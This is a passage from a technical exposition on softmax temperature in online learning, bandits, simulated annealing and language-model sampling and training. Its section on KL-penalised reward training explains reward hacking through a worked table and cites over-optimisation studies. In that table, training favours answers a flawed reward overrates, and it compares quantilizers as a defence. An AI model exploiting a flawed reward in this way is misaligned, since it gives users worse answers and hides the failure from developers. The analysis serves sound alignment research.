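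The equation can also have several solutions. Suppose that each round the chooser either stops and gets nothing, or takes 0.2 and continues, with δ = 0.98 and T = 1. If she values the future at 9.98, continuing is worth 0.2 + 0.98 × 9.98 = 9.98, so she almost never stops by mistake, and the future is indeed worth 9.98. If she values the future at 0.325, continuing is worth only 0.52, so she stops by mistake 37% of the time, and the future is then worth 0.325. Both values therefore solve the equation. With the log-sum-exp, the only solution is 10.002.

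Asadi and Littman (2016) published the first example with two solutions in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. The example is a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.98. They ran SARSA, a standard learning method that updates its estimates from experience, at an inverse temperature of 16.55. The estimates jumped back and forth between the two solutions and never settled.

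Their remedy is the log-mean-exp, T log((1/n) Σ exp(Q/T)), which they call mellowmax. If no Q value changes by more than d, each exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(d/T), so the result changes by at most d, and the calculation converges. Mellowmax is the value of a menu in the deliberation-cost model with an even default, so four options worth 2.5 each are together worth only 2.5.

The weighted average remains usable in practice despite its instability. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates overstates the true value on average. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. According to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), both the weighted average and mellowmax reduce this overestimation. Mellowmax reduces it further, but the weighted average approaches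 the true maximum faster as the temperature falls.

### Exponential weights

The softmax rule can also be used without a model of the future. In each of N rounds, a chooser picks one of n options and then sees every option's payoff, a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs can follow any pattern, even one designed by an opponent who knows her method. She measures her performance by her regret, which is the total payoff of the best single option minus her own expected total.

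Always choosing the option with the highest total payoff so far can fail completely. Suppose the first of two options pays 0.5 in round one and the second pays 0, and in every later round the option that is behind pays 1 and the leader pays 0. Someone who follows the leader earns nothing after round one, while either option alone pays 1 in about half the rounds.

The exponential weights method, also known as Hedge, gives each option a weight of exp(η × its total past payoff) and picks in proportion to the weights. This is the softmax rule on past totals, with a temperature of 1/η. A bound on the regret follows from tracking the log-sum-exp of the totals,

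W = (1/η) log Σ exp(η × total).

Before the first round every total is 0, so W = (log n)/η. In each round W grows by (1/η) log Σ p(a)exp(ηu(a)), where u(a) is the round's payoff from option a. By a standard inequality for payoffs between 0 and 1, this is at most her expected payoff plus η/8. At the end W is at least as large as the best option's total. Putting these together,

regret ≤ (log n)/η + ηN/8.

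The first term comes from starting with equal weights, and the second from reacting too strongly to each round. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 log n/N), which gives a regret of at most √(N log n/2). *From Many Models, One* (2025) gives both figures. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a cruder inequality, with η/2 in place of η/8, and get a bound twice as large.

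For ten options and 1,000 rounds, the best η is 0.136, the temperature is 7.4, and the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. For 100,000 rounds, the temperature is 74 and the regret is at most 339, or 0.0034 per round. The temperature depends on the length of the game and the number of options, not on who is playing. It also has the units of payoff. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) allows payoffs up to any amount h, and its bound on the regret per round, 2h√(log n/N), is proportional to h.

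A longer game calls for a higher temperature because the total payoffs grow. The same rule can be written with average payoffs, which are the totals divided by the number of rounds so far, t. Its temperature is then 1/(ηt), which falls from 7.4 to 0.0074 over the 1,000-round game. Whether the temperature rises or falls therefore depends on whether the formula uses total or average payoffs.

If she does not know N, she can use η = 2√(log n/t) in round t, so that the temperature on totals rises in proportion to √t. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) reports that her regret is then at most √(N log n) whenever the game stops, about 1.4 times the bound for someone who knew N. No method can achieve a lower order of growth in the worst case. Most sequences are easier than the worst case, and a variant called AdaHedge adapts to them. It measures how much W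 has exceeded her expected payoff so far and raises the temperature only as that gap grows. When one option is clearly best, both the gap and the temperature stay small.

### Exploring with softmax

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the chooser sees only the payoff of the arm she pulls. She therefore has to sometimes pull arms that look worse, in case she has misjudged them. Boltzmann exploration applies the softmax rule to each arm's average payoff so far. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) used a fixed temperature in its experiments, citing evidence that lowering the temperature over time gave no practical gain. But at a fixed temperature the chooser keeps pulling bad arms at a constant rate, so in a long enough game she has to lower it.

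Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that no steady cooling schedule works well for every problem. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and a better one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The chooser tries each arm once, then follows the softmax rule from round three, with inverse temperature 4 log t in round t. With probability 0.4, the better arm pays 0 on its first try. Its average is then 0, so the odds against choosing it in round t are exp(4 log t × 0.5) = t², and the chance of choosing it is 1/(1 + t²). This chance shrinks so fast that the chooser has a 68% chance of never trying the better arm again. Overall, about 27% of choosers stay with the worse arm forever and lose 0.1 per round on average.

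If she cools half as fast, with an inverse temperature of 2 log t, the odds are t instead of t², and she always returns to the better arm eventually. But once she knows both averages accurately, the odds in its favour are only exp(2 log t × 0.1) = t^0.2, so after a million rounds she still pulls the worse arm 6% of the time. When the gap is below one half, as it must be in this example, any schedule that cools fast enough to stop these wasted pulls also cools fast enough to cause the lock-in.

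The problem is that all arms share one temperature, so the softmax rule treats an average of 0 from one pull exactly like an average of 0 from a thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this using the equivalence between softmax and Gumbel noise. They add Gumbel noise to each arm's average, with a scale proportional to 1/√(number of pulls), and choose the arm with the highest result. The noise shrinks as an arm is pulled more, so arms pulled less often keep getting chances. The regret then grows at most in proportion to the square of log N, and the gap need not be known in advance. Because the noise scale differs between arms, the choice probabilities no longer follow the softmax formula.

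They also found a shared schedule that works, which keeps the inverse temperature at 1 for a long first phase and then cools abruptly. But the length of the first phase depends on the gap and on N. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first phase lasts about 120,000 rounds.

Later work shows that the negative result does not hold for every softmax rule. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) keeps the softmax formula but replaces the averages with scores that change a little after every payoff. With two arms, the gap between the scores grows in proportion to the chance of picking the lower-scoring arm, so the growth slows as that chance shrinks. The chance then falls only about as fast as 1/t, which is slow enough for the method to return to that arm and settle on the best one.

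Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, keep the plain averages and a shared schedule but assume that there are many arms, enough of them good. If a thousand arms have average payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten are within 0.01 of 1. A chooser who abandons one of these after bad luck has others to turn to, and when the softmax rule picks an arm other than the leader, it mostly picks another good one. They prove that with about √N arms the regret grows roughly like √N, which is close to the best possible. Their schedule cools much faster than the one that locks in with two arms. The result depends on the assumption about good arms, and they note that the old failure remains when there are few arms.

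Someone who runs a bandit to collect data for later analysis may not want to lower the temperature at all. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies choices that depend on information about each case, such as a patient's age. It examines when the choice probabilities settle down, which allows reliable conclusions from the data. With two common ways of estimating payoffs, they settle if the temperature is high enough, even if the model of the payoffs is wrong. At a high temperature, a change in the estimates barely changes the choices, and so barely changes the data used for the next estimates.

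### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing uses a falling temperature T to search for the lowest-energy state when there are too many states to list, such as all the routes through a hundred cities. It builds on a method that the physicist Nicholas Metropolis and four co-authors published in 1953. At each step, the algorithm picks a neighbouring state at random. It moves there if that state's energy is lower. If the energy is higher by Δ, it moves with probability exp(−Δ/T) and otherwise stays.

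At a fixed temperature, the long-run shares of time in each state follow the Gibbs distribution. Take two neighbours x and y, where x has the lower energy, and suppose the method proposes each from the other equally often. Under the Gibbs distribution, moves from x to y occur in proportion to

exp(−E(x)/T) × exp(−(E(y) − E(x))/T) = exp(−E(y)/T).

Moves from y to x always succeed, so they also occur in proportion to exp(−E(y)/T). The two flows cancel, as they do in log-linear learning, and the distribution does not change. The method uses only energy differences, so it does not require computing the partition function.

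Options A, C and B are in a row in that order, with energies 0, 3 and 1. A walker who starts at B must pass through C, which is 2 units higher, to reach A. At each step she tries to go left or right with equal probability, and stays put if there is no option on that side.

| Temperature | Long-run share of time at A | Average steps from B to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.705 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 220 |
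| 0.2 | 0.993 | 88,000 |

A cold walker would spend nearly all her time in the best state, but she would take a very long time to find it. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues at IBM proposed starting hot and cooling gradually, as a metalworker anneals steel. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) recommends a starting temperature at which the walker accepts a good share of uphill moves.

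#### How slowly to cool

In 1988 Bruce Hajek showed that, for schedules of the form T = c/log t, the probability that the walker is in a lowest-energy state tends to 1 if and only if c is at least the critical depth. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) describes this depth as roughly the largest hill between a local minimum and the global one. In the example, the critical depth is 2.

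At step t the walker leaves B with probability ½exp(−2/T), which is ½t^(−2/c) under this schedule. If c = 2, this probability is 1/(2t), and its sum over all steps is infinite, so she is certain to leave eventually. If c = 1, it is 1/(2t²), and the sum is finite, so a walker at B at step two has a 72% chance of staying there forever. Fournier, Monmarché and Tardif (2019), in *Simulated Annealing in R^d with Slowly Growing Potentials*, describe the same balance for searches over continuous quantities, where the noise must be small enough to keep the walker near the lowest point and large enough to free her from other dips.

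The walker can get stuck at B just as a gambler can get stuck on a bad slot machine. In both cases, the chances of leaving shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Whether the temperature should fall, and how fast, depends on what it is for. The gambler's temperature should fall separately for each arm as she gathers evidence about it. The walker knows the exact energy of every state she visits, but her temperature has to fall slowly so that she can cross the hills between states. With exponential weights, there are no hills to cross and the player sees every option's payoff, so the temperature depends only on the length of the game and the number of options.

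#### Why practice cools faster

Cooling slowly enough to satisfy Hajek's condition takes too long to be useful. In a problem with three states and c = 2, the temperature takes e²⁰ steps, nearly half a billion, to reach 0.1. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) finds that the running time under logarithmic cooling grows exponentially with the ratio of the cooling constant to the desired accuracy.

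Practical schedules often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor instead. At 0.99 per step, it falls from 2 to 0.1 in about 300 steps. This violates Hajek's condition, and roughly one such run in five ends at B. But ten runs take only 3,000 steps, and the chance that all ten end at B is about one in several million. It also helps if the walker records the best state she has visited, because then it does not matter where she stops. At a constant temperature of 1, she visits A within 100 steps 96% of the time. In a large problem she still has to cool, because a hot walker rarely reaches the very good states.

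Changing the rule for moving can also speed up the search. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) alters the Metropolis step so that the constant in the schedule is at most the second-largest hill on a path, rather than the whole climb. For some problems, the altered search provably converges under schedules that cool faster than logarithmically.

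## Temperature and KL penalties in language models

Simulated annealing lowers the temperature to find the state with the lowest energy. Users of a language model can sometimes lower its temperature too, but this favours the most probable words, which are not always the best ones.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token by the softmax rule, p(token) ∝ exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is a random utility model with Gumbel noise of scale T. Anyone who runs the model can read the scores and set the noise, whereas an economist studying shoppers has to infer the payoffs and guess the noise.

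### What the scores stand for

Pretraining adjusts a language model to raise the log-probability, at T = 1, of each token that came next in a large body of text. Suppose 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one token and 30% with another, and the model gives the first token probability p and the second 1 − p. The average log-probability, 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.7, because any other p lowers it by KL((0.7, 0.3) ‖ (p, 1 − p)). A perfectly trained model would therefore have scores equal to the logs of these frequencies, plus the same constant for both tokens.

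The scores are log-probabilities of text, not payoffs, so a popular error scores higher than a rarely written truth. Unlike payoffs, they have a fixed scale, because T = 1 reproduces the frequencies in the text. At T = 0.5, odds of 7 to 3 between two words become 49 to 9, and the more common word comes up 84% of the time.

In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) note that the formula has no term for the physical temperature of the hardware or for whether the token is correct. They also argue that the entropy of the next token cannot reflect whether a question is familiar, because it depends only on the model, the temperature and the preceding text. That doesn't follow, since the preceding text contains the question. Their better evidence is an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, in which a 70-billion-parameter model answered every question about established results but only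 17% of those that required extrapolation, with almost the same average entropy on both.

### Cooling tokens and cooling whole texts

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely endings follow A, and only one follows B, so the three possible texts have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature of each token's distribution gives different text probabilities from lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole texts.

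| Temperature | Each token cooled: A1, A2, B | Whole texts cooled: A1, A2, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.346, 0.346, 0.308 | 0.265, 0.265, 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.275, 0.275, 0.450 | 0.317, 0.317, 0.366 |

At T = 0.5, the token rule squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get odds of 0.36 to 0.16 for A, then splits A's share equally between its two endings. The three texts therefore get weights of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the whole texts instead gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. The token rule is a Gibbs distribution at each step but not over texts. Below T ≈ 0.58 it makes the most probable text the least probable, whereas a Gibbs distribution over texts never changes their ranking.

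The token rule ignores the value of what follows each token. The soft Bellman equation adds the value of A's endings to its score. This value is T log Σ p(ending)^(1/T), which is −0.347 at T = 0.5. Including it lowers the probability of A from 0.692 to 0.529, and the two methods then agree. At T = 1 the term is log 1 = 0 for every token, so it makes no difference. At other temperatures nobody can compute it exactly for ordinary text, because the sum covers every possible continuation.

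Users will not always want to cool whole texts. If A1 and A2 are two wordings of the same answer, that answer has a probability of 0.6, yet cooling towards zero always produces B because B is the most probable single text. When each paraphrase has its own payoff, counting paraphrases separately raises the answer's total probability. Here they share a fixed probability, so cooling penalises an answer for having many wordings.

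### What providers let users set

Many programs also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, top-p sampling at 0.9 drops the last option, whereas softmax alone gives every option a positive probability.

In 2026 several leading providers restrict these controls or have removed them. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model, which Anthropic launched in June, requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be at least 0.99 or unset, and does not offer top-k. Anthropic's *migration guide* describes Fable 5.1 as having the same programming interface as Fable 5. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that this model ignores all three settings. According to a table in *Request for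 Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

Users of these models can usually set the amount of reasoning instead of the temperature. A model that reasons writes many tokens before its answer, and a temperature would act on all of them. The probability of an answer is a sum over the lines of reasoning that lead to it, so it need not change with T in any simple way.

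### Training with a reward and a KL penalty

A language model's payoffs come from later training, which uses rewards that developers fit to people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a coefficient times KL(p‖q), where p is the model being trained and q is the model before this stage. The coefficient is the temperature, although the textbook calls it β, the usual symbol for the inverse temperature.

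As with any chooser who pays to depart from a default, the best distribution is

p(answer) ∝ q(answer)·exp(reward/T).

Unlike sampling temperature, this T applies to whole answers. Training programs still apply the penalty token by token, because the log of p(answer)/q(answer) is the sum of the log ratios for the individual tokens. They usually add the reward at the end of the answer.

If text A1 has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0, the best probabilities at T = 1 are 0.538, 0.198 and 0.264, and the first token is A with probability 0.736. Halving T squares the factor exp(reward/T) but leaves q unchanged, so the odds between the two unrewarded texts stay at 3 to 4. Halving the sampling temperature of the finished model instead changes those odds to about 0.93 to 1.

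#### What training reaches

The formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Suppose the original model writes a certain answer once in a billion attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of the next best answer. At T = 0.01, the optimal model almost always writes this answer, because the higher reward multiplies its odds by at least e¹⁰⁰, which is far more than a billion. But a training run that samples a million answers will probably never sample it.

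*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference model with lowering the temperature. Resetting means training in rounds and using the model from each round as the reference for the next. If every round reached its optimum, i rounds at temperature T would give q·exp(i × reward/T), the same as keeping the original reference q and lowering the temperature to T/i. In the experiment, lowering the temperature did better than keeping it fixed but worse than resetting the reference, so at least one of the two methods did not reach the shared optimum.

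The effect of a KL coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used coefficients of 0.01, 0.005, 0.1 and 0.01 for four small models. For two of them, it chose the coefficient by trying six values between 0 and 0.2. At the optimum, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by 22,000 if the coefficient is 0.01, and by 2.7 if it is 0.1.

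Some developers use no KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training that succeeded without one, using rewards computed by rules. Without the penalty, the temperature is zero, and the Gibbs formula implies only that the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward.

### When the reward is wrong

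A learned reward is the true value of an answer plus an error, so the optimum multiplies q by exp(value/T) and by exp(error/T). Lowering T strengthens the effect of both. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are good, with a true value of 1 and a learned reward of 1. Another 89.9% are ordinary, with both equal to 0. The remaining 0.1% are overrated, with a true value of −2 and a learned reward of 3.

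| Temperature | Good | Ordinary | Overrated | Average learned reward | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very high | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.755 | 0.017 | 0.279 | 0.195 |
| 0.8 | 0.270 | 0.697 | 0.033 | 0.369 | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.440 | 0.198 | 0.955 | −0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.856 | 2.677 | −1.603 |

The learned reward keeps rising down the table, while the true value peaks near T = 0.8 and then falls sharply. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its judgements. The gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then fell.

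Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and ask how much divergence a given amount of data can support. They assume that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and unrelated to the original model's choices. By the payoff-minus-KL formula, for any t > 0, t times the average gain, minus the KL divergence K, is at most the log of the average of exp(t × gain) under the original model. That log is at most t²σ²/2, so the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimising this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

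The data set another limit. With M comparisons, a reward model has information on at most 2M answers, and only a fraction of these, r, suits any one question. The best of about 2rM normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log(2rM)) above the average. Putting the two limits together, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2rM)}),

so the divergence worth allowing grows only with the log of the amount of data. If every answer suits every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

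Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and either reweighted them by exp(reward/T) or kept the answer with the highest learned reward among N draws (best of N). The peak gold reward grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and M itself explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better with noisy judgements, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers did not train a language model on these rewards, so the results concern the optimum and not what training reaches.

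The theory explains the plateau better than the fall. In its constructions, an answer's learned reward is its average true value given all the data, so the average learned reward of the model's answers equals their average true value, and optimising harder cannot lower the true value. The true value collapses in the table because the learned reward for overrated answers is wrong on average. A low temperature is therefore dangerous when the reward model doesn't reduce its estimates for answers it knows little about.

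*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as keeping the language model near the answers on which developers trained the reward model, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. The *Wasserstein* paper objects that the penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward. Both are right. In the table, relying on the penalty alone at T = 0.8 keeps overrated answers rare but leaves 70% of answers merely ordinary.

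### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It ranks the answers by learned reward and samples from the top fraction f of the original distribution, keeping the original odds within it. In the example with f = 10%, the top fraction contains all the overrated answers, which make up 0.1% of the original distribution, and enough good answers to make up the other 9.9%. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the original model is log(1/f), here 2.30. The table compares it with the Gibbs rule at the same divergence, which needs T ≈ 0.42, and with the best of ten draws.

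| Rule | Good | Ordinary | Overrated | Average learned reward | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibbs, T ≈ 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.46 | −0.41 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Best of ten | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The Gibbs rule gets the highest average learned reward of any distribution with a given KL divergence from the original. The quantilizer gets the highest average among distributions that never multiply an answer's original probability by more than 1/f. Under this cap, moving probability from a lower-ranked answer to a higher-ranked one that is still below its cap raises the average reward. Such moves are possible until the top answers are all at their caps, which gives the quantilizer's distribution.

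The cap is the right constraint for someone who fears harms that the reward doesn't measure and knows only that the original model does little harm on average. If the original model's average harm is C, a distribution under the cap does at most C/f, whatever the harm is. A distribution that breaks the cap for some answer does more than C/f if all the harm lies in that answer. A KL limit gives no such guarantee, because it restricts the average of log(p/q), and a rare answer can become many times more common while adding little to that average. In the Gibbs row, overrated answers are about 370 times as common as under the original model.

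A KL limit is enough when the errors are normally distributed under the original model, because the bound of σ√(2K) then applies to them too. Normal errors with the same standard deviation as those in the example, 0.16, would inflate the average reward by at most 0.34 at this divergence, but the actual inflation is 1.87.

The example favours the quantilizer, because the overrated answers are very rare and f is a hundred times larger. With f = 0.1% it would choose only overrated answers. It also uses only the ranking, so it treats a brilliant answer and one that barely makes the cut alike, which wastes information if the reward is accurate. The guarantee also applies only to a single draw. If the rule samples from the top tenth at each of a hundred tokens, the probability of a whole text can grow by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee gives no protection. Keeping the best of N whole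 answers is an easy substitute, since it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than N.

### Fitting a temperature to a model's decisions

Several studies in 2026 estimate how precisely language models choose between options. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to pick between portfolios with different returns and risks by writing a single token. For models whose scores they could read, they regressed the gap between the two options' scores on the differences in return and risk. The slope κ is the change in the score gap per unit of payoff. Every model was risk-averse, and nearly all the rankings were consistent.

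The same scores failed the test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Within one prompt, the softmax formula guarantees that the odds of A over B don't depend on C's score. But adding an inferior third portfolio changes the prompt, and the model then computes new scores for A and B. Moving an option to another position in the list also changed its score. The formula describes exactly how the program draws the token, but it doesn't make the model's choices consistent from one menu to the next.

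For models whose scores are hidden, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate precision from sampled choices, which determine only the ratio κ/T. The fitted precision therefore depends on both the model's disposition and the temperature that the provider or the experimenter chose. Multiplying by a known T removes the effect of temperature for a one-token answer, but not for an answer that follows a long stretch of reasoning.

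Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, varied the sampling temperature in tasks using insurance claims and bets on urns. The fitted sensitivity to expected utility fell as the temperature rose for GPT-4o, but Helzner detected no such fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score gaps may have been too large for the temperature change to show in its choices. A score gap of 10, for example, gives odds of about 22,000 to one at T = 1 and even longer odds at T = 0.5.

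Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, found that some randomness helps when several answers go to a vote. An adviser who always follows the evidence would say "sell" whether the evidence is slightly bad or very bad. An adviser who follows the softmax rule might say "buy" 27% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second, so counting many such answers shows how strong the evidence is. In their tests on probability and mathematics questions, majority votes of three or five answers did better at T = 0.5 than at T = 0.

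#### Precision in games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted the logit response rule to language models playing a bluffing game. The precision λ ranged from 0.53 per point of payoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. They warn against treating λ as a measure of rationality, since it depends on the payoff units and on the sampling temperature, which was nominally 1 throughout. A baseline in which each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. Rewording the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing on low cards from 8% to about 65% and left Claude Haiku's near 59%.

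They also withdrew results from their first version. In 1,274 of 1,280 turns, Kimi K2 used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded a default move. The λ they had published for Kimi K2 therefore described the program's default moves.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how pooled data can look like softmax choice. Six models played matching pennies with unequal prizes. When they reasoned first, the row players chose the action with the larger prize 95% to 99.7% of the time at the highest prize, close to the 96% of people in an earlier experiment and far from the equilibrium rate of 50%. But most of the models' choices were not random. In 65 of 72 unequal-prize versions of the prompt, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times. When the prizes were equal, it always chose whichever action was listed first, so the pooled rate was 50% only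 because Foster varied the order. A temperature fitted to that rate would measure variation in the prompts.

Raising the sampling temperature pushed choices towards an even split, which is the equilibrium for the row player but not for the column player when the prizes differ. It also did not help models choose a letter with a stated probability. When asked for unequal odds, most models nearly always chose the likelier letter. Their average error with reasoning was 16 to 19 percentage points. When Foster gave them a random-number tool, the error fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.
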